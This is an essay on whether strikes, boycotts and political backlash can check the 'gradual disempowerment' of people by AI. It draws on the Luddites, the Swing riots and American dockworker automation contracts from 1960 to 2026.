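# Democratic backlash and organized resistance as a brake on delegation to AI

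## The claim that people will stop AI from taking over their roles

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as people hand over work and decisions to artificial intelligence little by little. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. In this scenario, firms, governments and private people hand over one task after another because each handover benefits them, and in the end people can no longer steer the institutions they live under. This can happen without a machine seizing control, whereas most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI dealt either with such a seizure or with deliberate misuse, such as the design of a bioweapon.

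A common first reaction to the idea of AI taking over people's roles is that people wouldn't allow it. Workers would strike, voters would vote out any government that let it happen, and customers would take their money elsewhere. The claim is about politics and history, so evidence can support or weaken it, and it has some serious defenders.

### Why societies serve people at all

Kulveit and his co-authors observe that economies and governments, for all their failures, mostly give people something like what they want. This is partly because people apply explicit pressure by voting, striking, boycotting, and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and his co-authors think implicit pressure matters more, because economies and states cannot run without human work and thought, and so have to keep people reasonably fed, educated and willing.

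Their example is a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can buy one any day because farmers, shippers and baristas all earn a living from it, and the buyer can pay because somebody pays for the buyer's work. No one has had to vote for this to happen. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century, so people take part in the exchange as both buyers and workers.

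States similarly depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, treat this dependence as a main reason governments became more responsive to the governed. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order. Governments have less reason to be responsive in rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in January 2026.

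AI could end the need for human workers. A calculator does arithmetic but leaves a person to decide what to calculate and why, while a sufficiently capable AI system could do both. Ending that need would weaken the implicit influence people have because their work is needed, along with explicit means of control such as strikes and boycotts, which depend on the same need. A strike costs an employer little if software can do the work, and consumers without wages have few purchases to withhold.

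Competition pushes firms to delegate to AI, because a firm that has a person check every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. Governments face the same pressure from other governments. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to acquire, which would make the machines more necessary when they arrive. Duvenaud adds that the pressure to delegate need not feel like greed. Once an AI surgeon is clearly better than a human one, a hospital that leaves a human in charge of the operation will look reckless with the patient's life.

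Kulveit and colleagues describe a severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. In relative disempowerment, which is milder, people may keep getting richer and the usual economic figures look good, but people have less and less influence. The milder version is a bigger problem for anyone relying on public anger to stop AI from taking over people's roles, because it gives people so little to be angry about.

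### The case that people will resist

Petr Jedlička, who works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives the fullest statement of the sceptical reply in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many lesser harms from AI accumulate until society breaks down. He objects that every feedback loop in both scenarios makes things worse. For example, companies grow rich, buy influence, and grow richer. Neither scenario includes a loop in which harm provokes opposition and that opposition slows down whatever caused the harm. He writes that people appear in them as "relatively static onlookers".

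Jedlička thinks this is bad sociology and illustrates why with a bank run. When depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was solvent. If enough people come to believe that AI will displace them, they may act before it does, and their actions could make the forecast false. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such anticipation becomes strong enough to change how companies develop AI and how governments regulate it. He cites the English machine breakers as a precedent and notes that many of the people under threat this time are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. He also expects the outcome to differ between countries, whereas the paper describes a global and permanent loss.

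The charge is mostly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and regulation, but only to explain why they would lose their force or to propose them as remedies. They say little about resistance that breaks out unprompted and changes the course of events. Jedlička claims less than his tone suggests. He concedes that a state may suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, and that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before any unrest interrupts it. He argues only that the future could unfold in more ways than the paper allows.

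The slowness of the process can support the sceptic's case. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that by the time a coup is visible it may be too late to respond, whereas a slow loss of influence leaves years to study and correct the problem, with help from AI systems. And if everyone really is losing influence, then everyone, including presidents and chief executives, has a motive to stop it.

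In 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the bolder prediction of a moral backlash, in which the public would come to regard AI research as evil and treat the people who do it accordingly. The trigger could be mass unemployment among white-collar workers, who are educated and politically active and would suddenly have a lot of free time, or it could be sexual uses of AI or violence committed with it. The stigma would then drive researchers into computer games or cybersecurity, which pay well and offend few people. Investors would sell, because disgust with a laboratory spreads to the company that owns it. Suppliers, including accountants and caterers, would find other clients. Legislation would come last and pass easily, as he thought it had for chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. Miller thought a backlash strong enough to slow the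 arrival of human-level AI was fairly likely before 2043.

Miller's precedents are weaker than they look, because neither poison gas nor human cloning had millions of paying customers. Cannabis did, and he cites it himself as an example of a stigma that wore off. His brake also works at a different point from a strike or a boycott. It would stop companies from building more powerful systems, but employers could keep using the ones they had already installed.

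The argument of Anton Leicht, in *Homeostatic AI Progress* (2025), turns on speed. "Homeostatic" means self-regulating, in the way that a body holds its temperature, and Leicht thinks that very fast progress in AI generates the friction that slows it. Some of the friction has nothing to do with politics: developers strain under their own growth, and chips that serve customers cannot at the same time train the next model. The rest is backlash. When automation reaches people's trades and arts quickly, institutions have no time to adjust, and some politician will collect the votes of the frightened. Leicht contrasts weaving, where machines came suddenly and skilled craftsmen rose up, with agriculture, where change came slowly enough for people to move to the towns and find other work. (The contrast is less clean than he makes it. English farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s.)

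Leicht directs this argument at forecasts of explosive progress, and it has some force against them. But it may support the opposite conclusion about gradual disempowerment. He writes that a "frog-boiling effect" stops working above a certain pace, which implies that it works below that pace. Farm mechanization met fairly little resistance, he says, because it was slow enough for people to move into other work. A slow handover to AI could meet just as little resistance while leaving people no other work to move into.

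### Five conditions

So the reply depends on five claims, all of which must be true for resistance to stop, slow or reverse a given handover to AI.

1. People notice the harm in time, which means before the employer or the state can manage without them. Leicht warned in July 2025 that the effects of AI on work "will look normal before they look existential".
2. The people harmed can organize. Jedlička's professionals perhaps can. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) gives a gloomier account of work under algorithmic management, where platforms change pay, hiring and monitoring faster than workers can respond together, and split up groups that used to bargain as one.
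3. They have leverage, the ability to impose a cost on someone who ignores them. Numbers and anger are not enough if nobody needs their work, their money or their votes.
4. What they win binds the places where firms and governments actually use AI. A contract covers the employers who signed it and a city's rule ends at the city limits. A higher level of government may also cancel the rule: *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes how some American jurisdictions answered organized opposition to data centres and police algorithms with stricter requirements for public input, while others moved to override local review altogether.
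5. The win lasts. Contracts expire, temporary bans run out, and the machine that workers kept out this year will be cheaper and better in five.

The reply is more demanding than it sounds because all five conditions must hold. If each held four times out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. That number isn't an estimate, since the conditions are surely not independent (a strong union helps with organization, leverage and durability at once). But it shows how someone could find each condition plausible and still be wrong to think that all five will hold.

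### The answer to "wouldn't humans notice?"

Kulveit and colleagues raise almost exactly this objection to their own argument and answer "Not necessarily." They worry less that people will fail to notice the shift to AI than that the shift also puts pressure on the tools people would use to resist it. Suppose voters want the government to protect human work. The companies that profit from automation have more money every year to lobby that government and to shape what voters think, and each success brings in more money. State power and public opinion, which were supposed to hold the economy in check, shift towards the companies' side.

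A successful intervention can also leave people vulnerable in a new way. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports people out of taxes on AI profits, people still have an income, but they depend on the state's payments, while the state no longer depends on taxing their earnings. The paper calls this shifting the burden. Its outlook for direct limits, such as rules that require human oversight, is about as pessimistic. The more money a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and countries that adopt such rules alone may fall behind countries that don't. The paper predicts that such limits will serve "mostly as stopgaps", which implies that the fourth and fifth conditions will fail.

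In the interview, Duvenaud responded to the objection that "we won't let it get to that point". He argued that competition would force people to that point even if everybody preferred to keep humans in charge. Asked why good advice from AI systems would not protect people, he replied that people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it. His examples were the approach of the First World War and the way companies grow more bureaucratic with age, which everybody recognizes but hardly anybody stops. He allowed that loyal AI advisers might help people foresee trouble and coordinate against it, and said it is unclear which force would win in the long run. But he doubted that governments would let citizens have AI systems that are really good at organizing protest against the government.

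Kulveit later used the term "shell game" for a recurring pattern in these arguments, in which each specialist assumes that some other part of society will supply the safeguard. For example, the economy is supposed to keep serving people once it no longer needs their labour because the state will redistribute wealth, and the state is supposed to stay honest because citizens with money and a free culture will hold it to account. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* proposes that people could live on income from capital or from taxes on AI. Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights and taxes both depend on the state to enforce them, so each proposal relies more heavily on the state without explaining what would keep the state honest.

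The same complaint applies to the claim that "the unions will stop it" or "the voters will". Unions and voters are particular groups with particular powers, and one has to ask where those powers come from.

### Jobs and decisions

People discussing resistance to AI tend to conflate losing paid work to a machine with losing a decision to one, but either can happen without the other. A hospital could sign a contract protecting every nurse's post and then install software that ranks patients by urgency. If the nurses simply follow the software, they all keep their jobs, but its ranking determines who is seen first. A city that forbids its police to use facial recognition leaves a judgement to people, even though no officer's job was in danger.

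Much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear is AI taking over decisions while people keep their jobs. In their picture of a hollowed-out democracy, politicians stay in office but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them, and what existing law means. In the same comments, Kulveit compared this to the British tax office, which still collects revenue in the King's name although the King has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since one was beheaded in the process. That is a fair point about kings, but it leaves open whether people would fight as hard over politicians using AI to draft laws.

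The people harmed also differ. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* describes how American agencies use AI systems to help decide which families get food assistance and which children to remove from their homes. Those families share no workplace and cannot strike, but they can still resist. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) cites the Dutch movement against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, as proof that organized citizens can force a public argument that no internal check would have started. It adds that officials often treat such criticism as a challenge to their authority.

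Slowing job losses may still indirectly help people keep control of decisions, because people who earn wages, pay taxes and can strike have leverage in later disputes. But this works only while the employer needs their work. If a contract keeps workers employed alongside a machine that could do their whole job, they still have an income, but they can't put much pressure on the employer by striking.

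## Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

The English machine breakers whom Jedlička cites as a precedent belonged to two separate movements. Textile workers in the Midlands and the north attacked machinery from 1811, and farm labourers across the south and east attacked threshing machines in 1830. In both cases the government sent troops, and judges passed death sentences. The textile workers lost, and so did the labourers in most respects, although the threshing machines were slow to come back.

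### The Luddites

The first Luddites were framework knitters, who made stockings in the villages around Nottingham. Most rented their frames, and merchants called hosiers gave them yarn and paid them by the piece. The historian Adrian Randall explains in *'Engines of Mischief'* (2006) that the knitters objected less to the machine than to how some hosiers used it. A proper stocking came off the frame as a tube. Knitters had long used wider frames, without dispute, for goods such as pantaloons, but some hosiers now used them to make flat cloth, which they cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. These "cut-ups" took so little skill that women and apprentices could make them, and they appeared while the market was shrinking and piece rates were falling.

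The knitters believed that a charter from Charles II gave them the legal right to destroy frames used for fraudulent goods. They cited it in a declaration of January 1812, reproduced in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*.

Early in 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops and pulled the jack-wires out of the frames they objected to, which stopped the frames without ruining them. The hosiers wouldn't compromise, and on 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd at Arnold smashed 50 frames. More attacks followed in nearby villages. Two weeks later a public meeting of hosiers condemned the violence and recommended that the trade return to the old prices for properly made stockings. This arrangement seems to have held over the summer. Then trade got worse, the use of wide frames spread, and in November the smashing started again.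 By February 1812 the Luddites had broken about a thousand machines, at a cost of £6,000 to £10,000, according to The Victorian Web.

The name of Ned Ludd, a mythical apprentice who took a hammer to his own frame, then spread to other trades, whose workers had different complaints and did want labour-saving machines gone. Someone using Ludd's name wrote to a Yorkshire cloth finisher, telling him to take down his shearing frames, which trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, or expect a visit from 300 men. A similar letter gave a Stockport manufacturer seven days to remove machines that prepared yarn for steam looms.

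They also tried legal means. The National Archives' *Record revealed* mentions formal petitions, public protests and letters to officials. In 1812 the knitters sent a delegate, Thomas Large, to lobby for regulation of their trade, but they did not get it. For decades Parliament had been repealing laws that controlled wages and apprenticeship or banned certain machines, despite repeated appeals from workers, as Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* recounts. It had also forbidden trade unions in 1799.

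The government sent 12,000 troops against the machine breakers, according to the historian Eric Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952), more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Army orders of February 1812, held by the University of Nottingham, required the infantry to patrol the villages until daybreak and to listen occasionally at the doors and windows of knitters who rented their frames, because the authorities suspected these knitters of breaking the frames themselves. Frame breaking was already punishable by 7 to 14 years in a penal colony. A law of 20 March 1812 made it a capital crime, although Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords.

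Judges seem never to have passed a death sentence under that law, preferring to use older statutes. Less than two years later, Parliament replaced the death penalty for frame breaking with transportation for life, but it restored the death penalty in 1817. The biggest set of trials, at York in January 1813, led to the hanging of 17 men. Some accounts put the total number of Luddites hanged at 60 to 70, which is probably too high.

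A University of Nottingham text attributes one execution, James Towle's, to the 1812 law. This can't be right, because his gang attacked a lace factory at Loughborough in 1816, after the law had lapsed. The gang destroyed more than 50 lace machines, and the owner, John Heathcoat, moved production to Devon.

### Bargaining by riot

Hobsbawm argued in his essay that much of what machine breakers did was "collective bargaining by riot". He was answering the view that they were lashing out at progress they didn't understand. Knitters worked at home in scattered villages and had no strike fund, so a hosier could usually find somebody else willing to take the work. Breaking the frame prevented anyone from doing that work on it. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham reported that one firm was vulnerable to an ordinary strike because most of its knitters owned their frames. Against hosiers who rented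 frames out, he reported, destroying the frames was perhaps the knitters' most effective weapon.

The method had worked before. Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. After weavers rioted in the West of England in 1726–27, Parliament approved a collective agreement that gave them most of what they wanted, in return for a perfunctory apology.

Hobsbawm gives less evidence on whether riots could keep a machine out, and his textile examples are mostly delays. Wiltshire shearmen who attacked mills in 1802 held up mechanization for some years, but by 1816 petitioners were complaining that cloth-finishing machines at Trowbridge were increasing daily. He also explains why so much resistance came too late. Employers tended to bring in machines when trade was good and displaced workers could find other work. By the time a slump made people angry,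 new workers were already running the machines, so the displaced workers could still smash them but had no bargaining power left.

Economic historians such as Joel Mokyr and Carl Benedikt Frey are more pessimistic about what the rioters could achieve. They think the British state's support for the machine owners was decisive. Hobsbawm partly agrees, writing that the innovators got their way "by means of the state." He thinks they did so even though most of the public sympathized with the machine breakers, including many small manufacturers who feared their larger rivals, and nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite.

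The government had not always sided with employers. In 1726 it reprimanded the clothiers for antagonizing their men and suggested that the two sides meet. From the 1790s the Home Office was far harsher toward workers. The weavers of 1726 and the knitters of 1811 used much the same tactics, and their outcomes differed in large part because the government took different sides. Employers also acted on their own. Heathcoat moved away, and cotton masters later turned to spinning machines built to defeat strikers.

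### The Swing riots

Threshing loosens grain from its husk. English farm labourers did it by hand in the winter, when there was little other work, and threshing could provide up to half their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine allowed one worker to do the work of five, and a water-powered one the work of ten.

In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent and spread along the roads. Labourers burned barns and haystacks, extorted money from farmers and parsons, and sent threats signed "Captain Swing". They attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year. The wave included more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Army units suppressed it, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the government commuted most of them.

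The labourers had many other grievances. The harvest was poor, landowners had enclosed the commons where labourers used to keep animals, and poor relief was under strain. The machines might have been only a convenient target. Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the machines' effect in *Rage against the Machines*. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, added the machines listed in official farming surveys, and matched these to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without.

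That comparison could understate or overstate the machines' effect, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, and parishes with machines may have differed in other ways that made riots likelier. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soil because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Yet clay parishes resembled the others in population density, spending on the poor, the share of land under cereals and, most importantly, the amount of unrest before 1830. If soil affected the riots only through the machines, any difference in rioting between clay parishes and the rest must come from the machines. The chance of a riot was over 40%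 in parishes with no heavy soil and under 20% in parishes with only heavy soil.

The resulting estimate is 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots for every extra machine. This is hard to take literally, because the average parish had 0.3 riots and a simple regression gives only about 0.35 to 0.39 per machine. Part of the explanation is that most machines are missing from the data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had ever advertised one. If each recorded machine stands for roughly nine real ones, each real machine led to about 0.7 extra riots. Even on this rough calculation, the machines remain an important cause.

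Labourers also reacted less to the machines where they could leave. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth call this result only suggestive because they couldn't use the soil method on the smaller samples. It fits Leicht's claim that people put up with mechanization when they have other work to go to.

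### Why the threshing machines were slow to return

Hobsbawm, who later wrote a history of the riots with George Rudé, thought the labourers' campaign was probably the most effective example of machine breaking. The labourers soon lost the wage rises they had won, but according to Hobsbawm, who gives no figures, threshing machines never came back in anything like their old numbers. An earlier working paper version of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* reported that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article leaves this out, so the claim shouldn't carry much weight.

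Farmers were presumably afraid of more riots, but many do not seem to have been very attached to the machines in the first place. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported in 1830 that where crowds had not yet destroyed the machinery, farmers had left it out for them. Magistrates in many places recommended that farmers stop using the machines, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, reminded the magistrates that the law protected machines as much as any other property.

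The farmers' attitude made some economic sense. They paid the local taxes that supported unemployed labourers, so a machine that put men out of work every winter saved them less than it appeared to. Caprettini and Voth mention an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many labourers to support that he had his land dug with spades instead of ploughed. Hobsbawm admitted that he could not tell how much of the labourers' success was their own doing and how much was due to employers who were happy to be rid of the machines.

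The central government backed the machine owners both times, so its choice of side can't explain why the two movements ended differently. The difference was that hosiers wanted to carry on more than farmers did. Troops could stop a crowd from smashing a threshing machine, but nobody could order a farmer to buy another one. Hosiers had a much better reason to persist, because cut-ups were cheap to make and any hosier who kept to the old prices had to compete with others who didn't. The knitters' demand was also harder to sustain, because hosiers had to keep paying the agreed rate every week in a falling market, while farmers only had to leave broken machines unrepaired.

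If this is right, the English precedent gives only limited support to the view that resistance will stop AI. The labourers delayed a machine whose owners could do almost as well without it. A company that stands to save most of its wage bill by using AI is more like the hosiers.

### Riots and the right to vote

The riots may have changed the electorate more than they changed farming. In 1830 at most 3% of the English population could vote, and the labourers were not among them. The Whigs, a party that favoured a limited extension of the vote, took office that November. In March 1831 their reform bill survived a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301, and the government called an election that became, in effect, a referendum on the bill.

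Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, compared the 1831 election result in each of the 244 English constituencies with the number of riots within 10 kilometres. Each additional riot raised the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies by about 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for how the constituency had voted before. The two groups' average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. On this estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%, an increase equal to 38% of the actual rise, though Aidt and Franck call it about half. Their other methods give larger effects, up to the whole rise.

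Two checks make the result more believable. The riots don't predict the results of the 1830 election, which came before nearly all of them, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. Voters apparently responded to violence they had seen for themselves and supported a modest reform in the hope of avoiding a revolution.

In a second study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck examined how individual members of Parliament voted when the bill passed by one vote. Rural riots near members' constituencies made no detectable difference to their votes. Urban violence had some influence, and petitions and peaceful meetings had more. The Swing riots therefore probably helped reform by frightening voters, without doing much to sway the politicians already in Parliament.

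People without the vote may therefore have helped to extend it by frightening those who had it. (It is much less certain that fear would have the same effect on a state that no longer needs its citizens.) But the labourers gained almost nothing. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%, and the new voters had property. In 1834 the reformed Parliament rewrote the Poor Laws, on which labourers without winter work depended, and Aidt and Franck count the new law among the policies that favoured the existing elite.

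## Dockworkers and port automation since 1960

American dockworkers in the 1950s had far more bargaining power than the framework knitters of 1811. Their unions were legal, and a shipping company in a dispute with them couldn't move the work elsewhere. On the West Coast, the union now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) had also won work rules that made employers hire more men than they needed. When labour-saving machines arrived, the union gave up those rules in exchange for money.

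### The 1960 agreement

Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, dates the decision to 1957. Dock labour was expensive, trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo from ships, and the union's leaders thought the government might impose worse terms if they held out. They treated the work rules as a kind of property that employers could buy from the members.

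In October 1960, the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented employers, signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) with the dockworkers' union. Dockworkers no longer had to unpack and reload a pallet on the dock before it went aboard. The minimum crew in a ship's hold fell from eight men to four where machines did the heavy work. The 2,100-pound limit on each sling load remained only for jobs that hadn't changed since the 1930s. If the two sides couldn't agree on a crew size for a new method, employers could set their own, and the men had to keep working during arbitration.

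In return, employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million. The annual payment was about 5% of what they spent on dock labour in 1960. The fund paid for retirement, death and disability benefits and a guaranteed minimum weekly pay. Only men who were already fully registered qualified for the guarantee, and only if machines or the new rules, rather than a slump in trade, had cut their hours. If a local union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund.

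Hardly anyone needed the pay guarantee for six years because trade boomed, partly due to the Vietnam War. In 1963 the union even complained that employers were making men work harder without buying machines, and demanded that they mechanize faster, according to the trade journal AJOT. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that $13 million was left in the fund in 1966, which the union paid out in $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 full-time men. The 1966 contract brought a large wage rise and $13,000 for long-serving men who retired, but it dropped the guarantee.

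In the employers' figures, which Keesling reproduces, dockworkers on the coast worked 23.8 million hours in 1960, 26.7 million in 1966, 19.7 million in 1970 and 12.0 million in 1977. They handled nearly three times as much cargo in 1977 as in 1960, and cargo per hour rose from 0.84 tons to 4.70. Keesling warns that this is a crude measure because the mix of cargo changed, and it can't separate the effect of the abandoned work rules from that of the shipping container.

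### The 1971 strike and automated terminals

Containers also allowed employers to move work off the docks. Cheaper workers, or members of another union, could pack a container at a warehouse many miles inland, leaving dockworkers only the job of lifting it. On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 ILWU members began the coast's first general dock strike in 23 years, mainly over who would pack containers and whether the pay guarantee would return. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974) records 134 days of stoppage, the longest dock strike in the country up to that time.

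President Nixon did not intervene in the strike until October, when dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts walked out too. He then obtained an 80-day injunction under the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law that lets a president seek a court order suspending a strike that threatens the nation's health or safety. The men struck again in January and settled in February 1972. They won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered workers and a charge of $1 a ton on containers that other people packed within 50 miles of a port.

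The federal government reversed some of these gains. A board set up to control inflation cut the first-year raise from 72 cents an hour to 42. In May a federal judge ruled that the container charge and the clause reserving the packing for ILWU members were illegal. Employers still operate a pay guarantee half a century later.

The ILWU made its next large concession in 2008, when it agreed that employers could automate whole terminals in return for substantial benefits, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025). Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes how driverless trucks and cranes have since replaced human operators entirely at the Long Beach Container Terminal. In a 2019 dispute over automating Pier 400 in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) could cite the contract. In the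 2023 negotiations, the union won a rule on how many mechanics an automated terminal must have, but S&P Global reported that the union had less success in offsetting its earlier concessions.

The remaining dockworkers earn a great deal. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* puts average 2024 earnings for full-time registered workers at $243,000, although the association represents employers, who have an interest in publicizing that number.

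### The 2024 strike on the East and Gulf coasts

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a separate union that represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, also took money for containers in 1960. That November, arbitrators in New York ordered shipping lines to pay between 35 cents and a dollar a ton on containers that ILA members hadn't packed, and members still receive these "container royalties". But the ILA never sold the right to automate a whole terminal.

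The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) had a contract that expired in September 2024. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Port workers’ next demand*, it banned fully automated equipment and allowed semi-automated equipment only after both sides had agreed on staffing. The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, wanted to ban semi-automation as well. On 1 October, his members began their first coastwide strike since 1977. President Biden declined to use the Taft-Hartley Act against them. They went back to work after three days with a promise of 62% more pay over six years, which raises the top hourly rate from $39 to $63.

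Automation was still unsettled, and talks broke down in November over semi-automated yard cranes. In December Daggett and his son Dennis, the union's vice-president, met President-elect Donald Trump. Trump then wrote that the money automation saved was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm it causes for American Workers". The two sides reached a deal in January, a week before a second strike was due, and Daggett gave Trump full credit for it. This was partly flattery, since the union had already shown that it could close the ports, but employers could no longer expect the incoming president to stop a second strike.

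The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) reports that nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract on 25 February 2025. The contract covers 24,000 container workers and runs until 30 September 2030.

### What the contract allows

The United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for the East and Gulf employers, has published the text. USMX and the ILA agreed to these terms:

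- Employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to handle containers. "Fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction".
- They may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.
- They may install semi-automated yard cranes, which stack containers on land, and operators may work these from a distance. A person must control the container's movement when the crane serves a ship or a truck. Each new crane needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is handling ships and trucks at the same time. Rail-mounted cranes already in use keep their existing staffing.
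- They may not use automation, artificial intelligence or quantum computing to do clerical work.
- Before buying other technology that changes jobs, an employer must notify the union and negotiate staffing. If local talks and then a joint committee fail, an arbitrator decides. An operator that breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the breach, the union may withhold labour.

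The staffing rule requires an operator for each semi-automated crane, which differs from what most people read at the time. In January 2025, before the text was public, Labor Notes reported that employers would add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in place, and that in New Jersey the new workers would maintain the equipment. At the semi-automated terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, one remote operator can run several cranes, which saves labor. Adding a mechanic for each crane would keep that saving but add the mechanics' wages. Requiring an operator for each crane removes most of the saving in busy hours, although the terminal can still stack its containers more tightly.

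Both sides claimed victory. Daggett said the union had won "full protections against automation", and USMX told its members it had a framework for introducing technology to modernize the ports. Both had grounds for their claims. The union kept its ban on full automation, got an outright ban on AI in the clerks' work, and recovered the half of certain container royalties that employers had been keeping. Employers got written permission for semi-automated cranes, an arbitrator who can end a deadlock over staffing, and concessions on absenteeism (The Maritime Executive, *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*, 2025). One consultant described the change as a door "cracked a bit" (quoted in Wiseman, *U.S. dockworkers approve a 6-year contract that will avoid a strike*, 2025).

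The Port of Virginia is moving fastest to add semi-automated cranes under the deal. It had 116 when the two sides reached the agreement and planned to add 36 within several years. In August 2025 the ILA sued the state's port authority, claiming that automated cranes had gone up at Norfolk without the consultation the contract requires. The authority replied, among other things, that the contract didn't bind it. Virginia law forbids state agencies to bargain with unions, so a separate operating company employs the dockworkers and belongs to USMX. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 on largely technical grounds (Chirls, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*). The cranes remain in place, though the union can file again.

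### Why so few people can stop so much

In November 2026, about 250 unarmed watchmen came close to a strike that would have closed much of the country's largest port complex, at Los Angeles and Long Beach. They check credentials and patrol terminals, and make up about 2% of the ports' ILWU workforce. The terminals where they work handle roughly 85% of Long Beach's cargo and a third of Los Angeles's. Employers expected thousands of other dockworkers to refuse to cross a picket line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative agreement on the day the contract ran out.

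Part of the watchmen's leverage was associational power, which came from other people's loyalty, and the rest was structural. The two ports move over 31% of the nation's containerized cargo, according to the Long Beach Post's *Strike vote by security workers threatens to halt most cargo*. Nobody can move a deep-water harbour or build a replacement during a strike. Timing adds to the leverage, because ships run to schedules and shops can't sell Christmas goods in January. The knitters' employers could wait out a stoppage more easily because stockings could be stored and sold later.

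Before the 2024 strike, Daggett predicted that within two weeks it would leave car dealers without cars to sell and builders without steel, and that both would lay people off. The ports where his members work account for just over half of US container capacity, according to City Journal's *Unions Are Resisting Tech Advances That Make Ports More Efficient*. A dock strike can therefore harm millions of people who have no say in the dispute, which also explains why presidents keep intervening.

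Cargo owners can sometimes get around a closed port by switching coasts. In 2026, Los Angeles and Long Beach gained business because drought disrupted the Panama Canal, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILWU Watchmen May Strike at LA/Long Beach*. But shippers can switch on a large scale only if the other coast has room and its dockworkers are working. Both ports were already breaking records that autumn, and in October 1971 simultaneous strikes on all the coasts left shippers with few alternatives.

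Dockworkers have had to make concessions where they face real competition. Shipping lines pay charges on each ton of cargo that ILA members handle, largely to fund the workers' benefits. In 2015 the ILA and USMX cut these charges from $5.10 a ton to 55 cents for cargo moving between the Caribbean and a group of southern ports, because the full rate made it hard for lines using ILA labour to compete on those routes. The current contract also includes an admission that any chance of winning back the work of packing containers depends on paying what local competitors pay. Dockworkers have much more bargaining power at the quayside, where ships have to stop, than they do a few miles inland.

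### Whether automated terminals are more productive

Employers say automation is necessary because American ports lag behind Rotterdam, Shanghai and Singapore. Daggett says automation doesn't improve productivity. The public evidence is too limited to settle the dispute, but it gives the employers less support than they suggest.

USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume after it installed rail-mounted yard cranes. USMX says hours worked rose by the same proportion. The terminal moved more containers per acre, which is valuable in a crowded port, but if USMX is right about the hours, each hour of labour moved about as many containers as before.

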